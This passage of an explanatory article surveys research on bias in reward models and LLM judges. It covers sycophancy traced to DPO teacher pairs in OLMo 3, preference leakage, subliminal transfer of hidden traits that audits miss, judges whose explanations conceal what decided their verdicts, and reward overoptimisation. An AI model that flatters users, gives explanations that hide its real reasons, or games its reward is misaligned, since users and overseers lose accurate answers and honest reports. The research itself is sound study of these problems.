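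H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 2 billion weights has an H with 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, and practical methods have to approximate it. The estimate also assumes that removing the label changes the model only slightly, which is reasonable for one vote but less so for 50,000.

### What the records still miss

compar:IA is unusually open, but its records have gaps in the places where a search for human bias would want to look. Because the service doesn't collect voters' age, occupation, education or location, nobody can reweight the votes to match the wider population. The mix of voters is also likely to change, since the service expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme.

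The records also don't show whether a voter read both answers to the end. Termignon and colleagues note that some voters may judge by length, tone or formatting, and that an answer may lose votes for arriving slowly.

Other gaps concern the models that wrote the answers. At first, the service ran open-weight models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), while proprietary models typically came with one. Some early votes against open models may therefore reflect missing instructions. Some companies hosting the models may also have served compressed versions without saying so. The operators also can't tell whether a proprietary model wrote an answer alone or with the help of other software.

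Finally, an automatic filter drops the whole conversation, along with its votes, when it detects personal data. This removes about 5 per cent of conversations from the public release. The gap is less serious for researchers, who can apply for the raw data.

### A trace that led to two models

A complete training record can help narrow down the source of a bias without identifying any label that caused it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated a bias in OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of post-training.

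The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models answered correctly. They then challenged each correct answer with one of 11 replies, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model switched 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The rate stayed about the same through later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the increase most likely came from the preference data used in DPO.

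That data consisted mainly of two sets of 125,000 pairs. In the first, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. In the second, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared these answers, because the larger model was assumed to write better. Training on the second set alone raised the rate to 35 per cent, while training on the first alone produced less than half of the original increase.

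When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels in the second set, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The prompts and answers were the same, so the direction of the labels must have caused the difference. The larger Qwen model also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain the connection. Suppose model C always writes the preferred answer and model R the rejected one. Given two answers A and B, one from each model, the probability that A is the preferred one is

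p_C(A) p_R(B) / [p_C(A) p_R(B) + p_R(A) p_C(B)]

where p_C(A) is the probability that C would write A. Dividing the top and bottom by p_C(A) p_R(B) turns this into sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with

r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]

The reward that fits the labels best is therefore high for anything that C writes much more often than R, whether or not it is good. Giving in to a mistaken user would get a reward of about log 22.5, or 3.1. This estimate is rough, because the pairs contain almost no mistaken users and the trained model has to generalise from other differences. Still, when the researchers trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of teacher models, the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results.

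Searching for individual examples that caused the bias was much less successful. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which rewarded giving in. Blank and colleagues then removed up to 60,000 pairs using an attribution method, which ranks training examples by their estimated contribution to a behaviour. This hardly changed the rate, although the same method works well for other behaviours. They conclude that each pair contributes a little to the bias.

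A developer who read these labels one by one would have found nothing wrong, but could have predicted the problem from a list of which models wrote the answers. This information is often missing. The records for Tülu 3, an earlier open project, don't include which model wrote each response, so Blank and colleagues couldn't repeat the calculation on that data.

These experiments trained policies directly on the pairs. The derivation applies equally to a separate reward model, but the experiments did not include one. If the result carries over, a developer could remove every human rater and still get a sycophantic reward model because of the two teachers it chose.

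### Searching a judge's training text

A developer who scores directly with an open model such as OLMo could in principle repeat this kind of investigation on the judge. With a closed judge, the developer can still save every answer and grade, and count how often each feature goes with a high grade. This shows what the judge favours but not how it came to favour it.

Open training data is also hard to use at full scale. The corpus behind OLMo 2 32B contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and only about one token in 3,000 comes from post-training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this corpus in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can find the longest match for any phrase without scanning the documents. It keeps the longest and most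 unusual matching phrases and shows up to ten documents for each.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. The tool also finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper on tracing computer code, reports that renaming a program's variables broke the longer matches into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first.

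Direct scoring adds another difficulty because the output to be traced is often a single number. The number 7 must appear billions of times in the corpus, and none of those passages explains why a judge gave one poem a 7 and another a 5. The tool can search for phrases from a judge's written reasons, but those reasons may omit what influenced the grade.

Attribution methods work from gradients, so they don't need matching words, but they take far more compute. Liu and colleagues considered influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Removing suspect text and retraining would mean pretraining the judge again, which few organisations could afford even if they had the data.

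A provider can also withdraw a judge before researchers finish studying it, a problem that doesn't arise with a trained reward model stored on the developer's own disk. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 as a judge in their main experiments. Google had withdrawn the model by the time they wanted to test an explanation of their results, so they had to use Gemini 2.0 instead.

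### Judges related to the policy's teacher

Li and colleagues studied preference leakage, a bias that no one can trace from the judge's history alone. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on another model's answers. If the judge is that other model, or a related one, it may prefer the familiar style even if it does not recognise the answers.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, one from the Mistral family and one from the Qwen family, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then acted as judges and compared the fine-tuned models on two standard benchmarks.

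The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60 per cent of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40 per cent. GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above the average of 50. The score is the mean of this excess for both students.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. That may mean neither judge favoured its own student, but two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, because the measure only detects differences between them.

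The bias was weaker when the judge and teacher were less closely related. It was about 19 to 22 per cent when the teacher had been trained on the judge's answers, 8.9 per cent when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they came from different series of one family. The bias also grew steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

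The judges did no better than chance at identifying answers from their own students. But a small classifier trained for the task matched answers to the three students with 82 per cent accuracy, so the teachers had left recognisable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

This evidence comes from evaluating finished models. Li and colleagues did not use a related judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. In their closest experiment, they trained students with DPO on each judge's choices between pairs of answers, and the score was only 5.2 per cent. In GRPO, the policy could still gain reward from answers that resemble its teacher's more than its other answers do. To find out whether this is happening, a developer needs to know where the policy's training data came from as well as who made the judge, but public collections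 often mix answers from several models.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

In preference leakage, a classifier can find the style in the text, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues told one model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to name the same favourite animal, although the data never mentioned one.

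Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, showed that labels alone can carry such a trait. An unbiased Qwen model wrote number sequences, and a second copy of the model acted as judge. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence became when they instructed the judge to love cats. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. A person checking the labels would have seen only pairs of number lists. Training on these labels made the first model favour cats more than a control did, and reversing the labels made it favour them less. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats or lions.

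*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gave the first demonstration with rewards in standard GRPO. The policies were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same model, either instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list. To separate the animal's effect from the other effects of training, Kim and Choi paired each run with another in which the judge preferred a different animal.

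The experiment covered 46 combinations of policy, animals, type of list and way of biasing the judge. In 17 of them, the policy's preference clearly moved towards the judge's animal. When both runs in a pair received the average of the two judges' scores, the effect disappeared, so the small difference between the scores must have caused it.

The hidden signals were mundane. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. Mentioning an animal also shifted the judge towards larger or smaller numbers, and this shift largely persisted even when the instructions were to hate the animal. These preferences had nothing to do with the quality of a list, but they were enough to change the policy.

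The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the animal that the policy named changed in only two combinations. Judges told to love harsh or rude answers also shifted how the Qwen policy described itself, by up to one percentage point on one measure. When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations, and they detected none with larger judges either.

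So subliminal learning does happen through reward signals, at least between copies of a small model. Direct scoring normally involves asking the judge for a grade, which Kim and Choi did not do. The weighted average that Lee and colleagues used also comes from a model's probabilities and might carry a similar signal, but that would need a separate test.

### Working backwards from the data

Preference data can sometimes carry traits from one model family to another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs, choosing those in which instructions to be sycophantic most increased a small OLMo model's preference for the chosen answer. The pairs looked ordinary, but DPO training on them made all five models in the study more sycophantic, including models from the Llama and Qwen families.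 A set selected with instructions to be evil made the models more likely to give harmful answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same selection method to other public sets, including HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant.

Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method for finding the trait. It looks for instructions that would make an untrained model agree with the data. It first adjusts a string of artificial input vectors to fit the data, then has the model put them into words one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that fit best. On number sequences from animal-loving models, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while most older methods never did. It was less reliable on the selected preference pairs. For one OLMo model it produced an instruction to do exactly as told and ignore any doubts, but one run with a Qwen model produced only advice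 to be playful and friendly.

SALVE needs the data, so it can help a developer who has a label set but not one who pays to use a judge model whose training history is unknown. Hu and colleagues tested it only on data that researchers had deliberately built to carry a trait.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is in ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. But Hu and colleagues produced a stronger effect by training only the embedding matrix, the part of a model that turns tokens into vectors. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 also suggests that something similar can happen by accident, since nobody had selected those pairs to carry a trait.

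Sycophancy may be especially hard to detect. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained models on a sycophantic teacher's outputs but excluded the words that marked agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's sycophancy, and four audits missed it in two model families. Because no check he tried on the data or the finished model was reliable, Madl recommends controlling which teachers and data enter the training pipeline for such behaviour. A developer who trains a reward model can control the source of its labels, but a developer who uses another company's pretrained model as a judge must rely on that company to control its training.

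## Testing a scorer for bias before training

A developer who can't inspect how a scorer was trained can still test the finished scorer. If it is biased towards flattery, it will give flattering answers higher scores, whether the bias came from raters, a base model or another company's data. How much a test can find depends on what the developer can see.

| What the developer can see | Trained reward model | Open judge | Judge behind an interface |
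|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Yes, cheaply | Yes | Yes, at a price per query |
| Stated reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written standard | No, though researchers can fit one to the scores | Yes | Yes |
| Internal activations | Yes | Yes | No |

The table assumes that the developer has the reward model's weights and that the reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning, can be tested in the same way as an open judge. With a rented judge, the developer can't inspect activations, as they could with a reward model, but can read the prompt and the judge's written reasons. Whether this is more useful for testing depends largely on whether the written reasons are the real reasons for the score.

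### What scores can show

Counterfactual pairs, which differ in one feature, work on both reward models and judges because every scorer returns a score or a verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests both kinds of scorer for 12 known types of bias. An exhaustive token search must score each of 100,000 or more tokens separately, so it is practical mainly for a scorer that the developer runs.

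Whether a test finds a bias can depend on the prompts used. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On 512 varied prompts, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the score. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly. A developer who tested only the varied prompts would have missed this model's preference for lists.

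A test also needs enough pairs. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10, and the difference between its grades for the two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√100, or 0.1 points, so a bias much smaller than 0.2 points is hard to tell from chance. A 0.2-point bias for lists would raise a policy's share of lists from 10 to about 15 per cent, given the rescaling and KL weight from the earlier example of a one-point bonus.

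### Whether a judge's reasons reveal its biases

A common argument for judges is that they explain their grades, so a reader can see what went wrong. Researchers have tested this by attaching an irrelevant label to each answer and checking whether the label changes the grade and whether the explanation mentions the label.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt labelled each text with a made-up date (1950 or 2025) or source (such as a human, an expert or a language model). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and left everything else the same.

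On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42 times when the labels were swapped. The researchers call this difference of 30 percentage points the verdict shift rate. It is a net figure, so it can understate how many verdicts changed. If ten verdicts moved towards the newer date and four moved away, the rate would be 6 points.

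Gemini shifted by 16 points on the questions and by 4 on the stories, though the 4-point shift could be chance with 100 pairs. Labelling one story as human-written and the other as machine-written shifted GPT-4o by 16 points and Gemini by 22 toward the story labelled human-written. The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of explanations that mention the label, was zero for both judges in every test. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

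*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with the same design. It covered six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for stories. The first number in each cell is the verdict shift in percentage points towards the later date, the educated author or the human author, and the second is the percentage of explanations that mentioned the label.

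| Judge | Date | Education | Human or machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 | 16 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 35 / 6.5 | 45 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5 | 74 / 13 | 25 / 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 | 25 / 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 | 11 / 0 |

A date label decided at least 71 of 100 verdicts by Claude 3 Haiku, so complete explanations would have mentioned it at least 71 per cent of the time, but Haiku's never did. GPT-4o and Gemini were much steadier than the other judges, but when their verdicts did shift, their explanations were no more likely to disclose the cause.

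Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects on verdicts. Gender labels shifted verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, and no explanation mentioned them. One possible reason for the small effects is that developers have tested for gender and racial bias for years and trained against it, though the study can't confirm this.

By contrast, the explanations overstated the influence of ethnicity. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its explanations and Gemma in 25 per cent, but the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points respectively. Someone who audited the judges by reading their explanations would have missed Haiku's strong preference for recent stories and suspected an ethnic bias that had no measurable effect on the verdicts.

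These results have limits. A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer to another, so a shift is not always a fault, although leaving the date out of the explanation still misleads the reader. The prompt asked only for a brief reason, and a longer one might have mentioned the label. The judges are now old, and they compared answers instead of grading them one at a time. Answers in a training run don't usually come with such labels, so the studies are better evidence about the honesty of explanations than about how far a scorer would mislead a policy.

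### Making the judge give evidence first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to separate the effect of a source label from any difference in quality. In most of their tests, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and the researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older summarising software. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then judged the pairs without labels, with labels, with the labels swapped and with meaningless badges.

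They compared three prompts. A plain prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A third told the judge to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then score the summaries using only those notes.

In one test, the judges gave a verdict and were then told that the labels had been swapped. With the plain prompt, they changed their verdicts 76 to 85 per cent of the time, and the list of criteria made little difference. With the evidence-first prompt, they changed them only 5 to 22 per cent of the time. Trust in the labels may not explain all of these changes, since some models also change their answers when a user merely challenges them.

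The study's main measure of label-following is harder to interpret. It is the share of the overall change in verdicts that went towards the summary the label favoured, so it can reach its maximum of 1 even if very few verdicts changed. With the plain prompt, it was 1 for the original labels and about 0 for the swapped ones. The same model had written both summaries, so the judges could not tell which labels were right. A judge that trusted labels should have followed both sets, so something else must explain at least part of the result.

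Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the padded version with the plain prompt, and 9 to 14 per cent with the list of criteria. Praise for the padding also appeared more often in the explanations when the prompt listed criteria. Confident wording had a similar effect. Listing criteria therefore made these judges easier to mislead, perhaps because padding can be mistaken for completeness and a confident tone for fluency.

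The evidence-first prompt reduced the movement to at most 2 per cent. But with that prompt the judges declared a tie on 82 to 94 per cent of near-identical pairs, compared with almost none under the plain prompt. The ties left few verdicts for a label to change, and tied answers also give the policy nothing to learn from in training. The researchers report no confidence intervals or repeat runs and tested only summaries, so the method needs more testing before a developer relies on it.

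### The best case for a written standard

A written standard can help more if each part of the reward has a number that developers can inspect. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's published constitution, a long description of how its Claude models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Many items rarely came up in their experiments, so they used 89. As in other rubric methods, the reward is a weighted sum of the item scores. To set the weights, the researchers had a model rank sets of answers under the constitution's guidance, then chose the weights that best predicted those rankings. They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The preference labels therefore came from models, although the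 same method would work with human labels.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings had rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. This preference was visible in the sign of one weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be spread across billions of weights and a developer would have to think of testing for it. Because the items overlap, though, part of a positive weight on sycophancy could reflect something that often accompanies it, such as warmth, if the other items measure that imperfectly.

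The researchers then changed the weight and measured the effect on trained models. Each model rated the same poem or mathematical solution out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models. It also reduced the gap for written arguments, which the training data had excluded.

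To catch such errors in general, Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. They left the two items for liberal and conservative arguments free, since neither is simply good or bad. The labels could still determine how much each behaviour mattered, but could not make an undesirable behaviour raise the score. The results were similar to those of the first version.

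A rubric can also block a bias that its items can't express. In another experiment, models recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men, to people with female or male names. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to GPT-OSS policies, which also began to recommend more stereotypical films. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotypical recommendations hardly changed. One rubric item recorded whether a model treated men and women differently, but no item recorded who benefited, so the labels couldn't directly reward the stereotype. For the same reason, the rubric couldn't learn a legitimate preference that its items don't cover.

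### What the weights don't show

A model still has to score each rubric item, and its biases can affect those scores without changing any weight. Suppose the weight on fulfilling the user's request is 0.5, and the grader scores this item 0.4 points too high whenever the answer is a list. Every list then gains 0.2 in reward. The weight is positive, as it should be, so inspecting it or constraining its sign would not reveal the error. To detect it, a developer would have to test the grader with counterfactual pairs, as they would without a rubric.

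In these experiments, the same base model wrote candidate answers, scored them, ranked them and then became the policy, so errors it made in all four roles would be especially hard to notice. A little sycophancy remained even with a large penalty, and the researchers attribute part of it to sycophantic answers that the grader missed.

To judge sycophancy, the grader also needed a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so that it could check whether the assessment had changed. Praise for a poem doesn't prove sycophancy, because the poem may be good. This comparison takes more work than reading one answer, and many rubrics don't include it.

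The training method also limits what the results show. The researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers. They didn't use reinforcement learning, so the policy couldn't search for answers that fool the grader or drift towards behaviour that none of the items covers.

Some trained reward models offer a similar breakdown. ArmoRM combines 19 named scores, including helpfulness, safety and honesty, into one reward. *Do Reward Models Encode What Their Labels Claim* points out that the breakdown makes a reward model easier to check only if the "safety" score measures safety. Otherwise the names could give developers false confidence.

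### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Researchers can also write a standard for a reward model that has none. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI calls ARGO. It trains a language model to write rubrics, and rewards that model when a judge following the rubric agrees with the reward model about which of two answers is better. The finished rubric is a readable guess at what the reward model rewards.

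They applied it to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The first rubric rewarded concrete results such as code and lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming it in a confident tone. The experts' rubric put more weight on accuracy and penalised invented details and false claims of having used a tool. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't reflect taste alone. For a third reward model, trained on people's choices between web pages, the rubric put layout ahead of function, and the reward model did favour a better-looking page with broken buttons.

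On new pairs, judges using rubrics for the first model agreed with it about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the rubrics leave about a quarter of the choices unexplained. The rubrics could also omit a bias that the judge and the reward model share, such as a preference for long answers, because adding it would do little to improve their agreement. Sodhi and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliably editing such a rubric would remove a bias from the policies trained with it.

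*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) breaks a reward down into a short weighted list of written goals and reports that these lists account for more than 90 per cent of the behaviour of popular open reward models. The method finds the goals by comparing copies of a policy saved during training, so a developer needs to do at least a trial training run before using it.

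### Reading a scorer's internals

With access to the weights, researchers can look for a bias inside the model as well as in its scores. Most trained reward models make this fairly easy. Before the scoring layer, the model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h, and the score is

r = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Suppose researchers compare long and short versions of many answers and find that length moves h along a direction d, scaled to length 1. The product w · d then shows how much the scoring layer rewards that movement. The simplest repair replaces w with

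w′ = w − (w · d) d

Since w′ · d = 0, moving h along d no longer changes the score. But if some good quality also moves h along d, the repair removes the reward for that movement too.

*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that changes only w, starting from a list of named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Once fitted, it can adapt to new data without knowing which answers people preferred. *One Bias After Another* found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence even in five high-quality reward models, despite years of work on these problems. It reports that its repair, which also removes a bias's direction, needs few labelled examples and works on unfamiliar data.

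A judge has no scoring layer of this kind because it writes its grade as text. Researchers can still study its activations if the weights are public. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes finding directions in a judge's activations that correspond to its scoring biases, then using them to strengthen or weaken a bias and to detect it while the judge is in use.

All these methods need somebody to name a bias first, but sparse autoencoders might not. They split a model's activations into many features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as swear words or weddings. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some on a reward model with 7 billion parameters and looked for the features that most affected the reward. They doubted that their version could find unwanted features in a large dataset without guidance, and weren't sure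 that it worked better than reading the answers that the reward model scored highly. Wang and colleagues first tried sparse autoencoders, had little success, and switched to a search that uses only scores.

### Searching for biases that nobody has named

In that search, a language model reads answers to the same prompt along with their rewards, and suggests features the high-scoring answers share. The instructions don't mention bias, because the model might otherwise just list biases it has read about. Other models then add each feature to answers or remove it, and the reward model scores the results. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats.

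A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores answers with it higher on average, but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the feature less than half the time. Wang and colleagues ran the search on 20 topics. They found 17 candidates in seven of the topics, and ten of these candidates passed a strict final test on new prompts. The candidates included claiming to have run a search and reporting its findings, and quoting a named official without a source. This led the researchers to test invented details about fictitious events directly. The reward model scored answers with such details 2.5 points higher on average, while the judge chose them 16 per cent of the time.

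The reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words, a bias few people would have thought to test for. The search found it partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typing error, which led to tests of spelling mistakes, then repeated words, and then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with spelling mistakes or repeated words.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain a reward model's choices. They tested each explanation by adding the proposed cause to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. For a reward model built on Llama 3, explanations from the best version of their model passed both tests 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for explanations from GPT-4o. Even with the best version, more than half of the explanations failed at least one test, so a plausible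 explanation of a score can easily be wrong.

From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, He and colleagues identified six possible biases, including repeating the user's details back to them and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. Retraining that reward model on examples that penalised these habits raised its score on a test of reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

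In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used models' explanations, which the cue studies had shown to be unreliable, only to suggest biases to test in judges. They collected cases where a judge chose the wrong answer, asked it to explain the mistake in more depth, and had a larger model look for possible biases in the explanation. They then tested each suspected bias by rewriting wrong answers to include it and checking whether the judge made more errors.

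The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, including a preference for novel information. Rewriting answers to exploit these biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The longer lists are less convincing than their length suggests, because a bias counted if it increased errors at all. The model with 48 biases had been wrong on nearly half of the original questions, so it was already close to guessing.

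Lai and colleagues didn't run the full search on commercial models because it would have cost too much. An affordable search would be most useful for these judges, because developers can't examine their internals. The researchers did use their method to build a harder test, on which four of five leading models did no better than guessing.

Automated searches let a developer find a wider range of biases, but each search still depends on somebody's choice of prompts, answers and standard of comparison. Wang and colleagues checked their own search by planting three known biases in a reward model. The first step often suggested the right feature even when the effect was weak, but it was much less reliable when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature. A policy in training may also start to write in ways that don't appear in any of the sampled answers.

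The standard of comparison can hide a bias too. Lai and colleagues used questions with correct answers, so their method excludes most of the open-ended tasks for which developers need a judge. Wang and colleagues' search can handle open-ended tasks, but it misses any preference that the reward model shares with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier model in the same series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was one of the three evaluators that chose flattering answers far more often than people did. If the newer model still has some of that preference, the search could miss a preference for flattery in the reward model.

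## How policies exploit trained reward models

Tests before training can't cover kinds of answers the policy hasn't written yet. If the scorer overrates one of them, the policy may learn to write it all the time. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the gold score (a more trusted measure kept out of training) rises for a while and then falls.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

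Measuring this curve with human judgements would be very expensive, because each point needs many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against each one. Because the gold model could grade as many answers as they wanted, they could track "true" quality, as the experiment defined it, throughout optimisation.

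They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gold score R, counted from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

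best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gold score peaks at 0.83, when n is about 43. Keeping the best of 60,000 answers would lower it to 0.16, even though the reward would be higher than at n = 43.

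Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative α − β log d − β is zero. The fitted α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, but β was smaller for larger ones, so a policy could move further from its starting point before its gold score fell. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a d of about 10 to about 20.

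A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

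The same pattern can appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained with rubric rewards on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2 per cent, around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, while the reward had climbed to 72 per cent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a flawed scorer can instead lead to steady improvement or an immediate decline, depending on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

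### Answers unlike the labelled ones

Random error in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Among answers with reward s, the average true quality is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in reward is real improvement. The policy improves less than the increase in reward implies, but it never gets worse.

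The gold score can fall only if the relation between reward and quality changes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mostly because the policy starts giving answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. Their example is length. Suppose the labelled answers run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer one usually wins because it is more complete. A reward model that adds a point for every 100 words fits these labels well, but so does one that stops adding points at 300 words, because no labelled answer is longer than that. If training produces the first model, an answer of 2,000 words earns 17 points more than one of 300, so training the policy on this reward pushes it toward long answers even when the extra words don't improve them.

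Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, add that noisy labels and neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts lead reward models to overrate length, phrasing and style, which a policy can easily change. They propose a remedy that describes each answer with a small number of non-negative factors and tracks the uncertainty in them, and they report much less overoptimisation with it.

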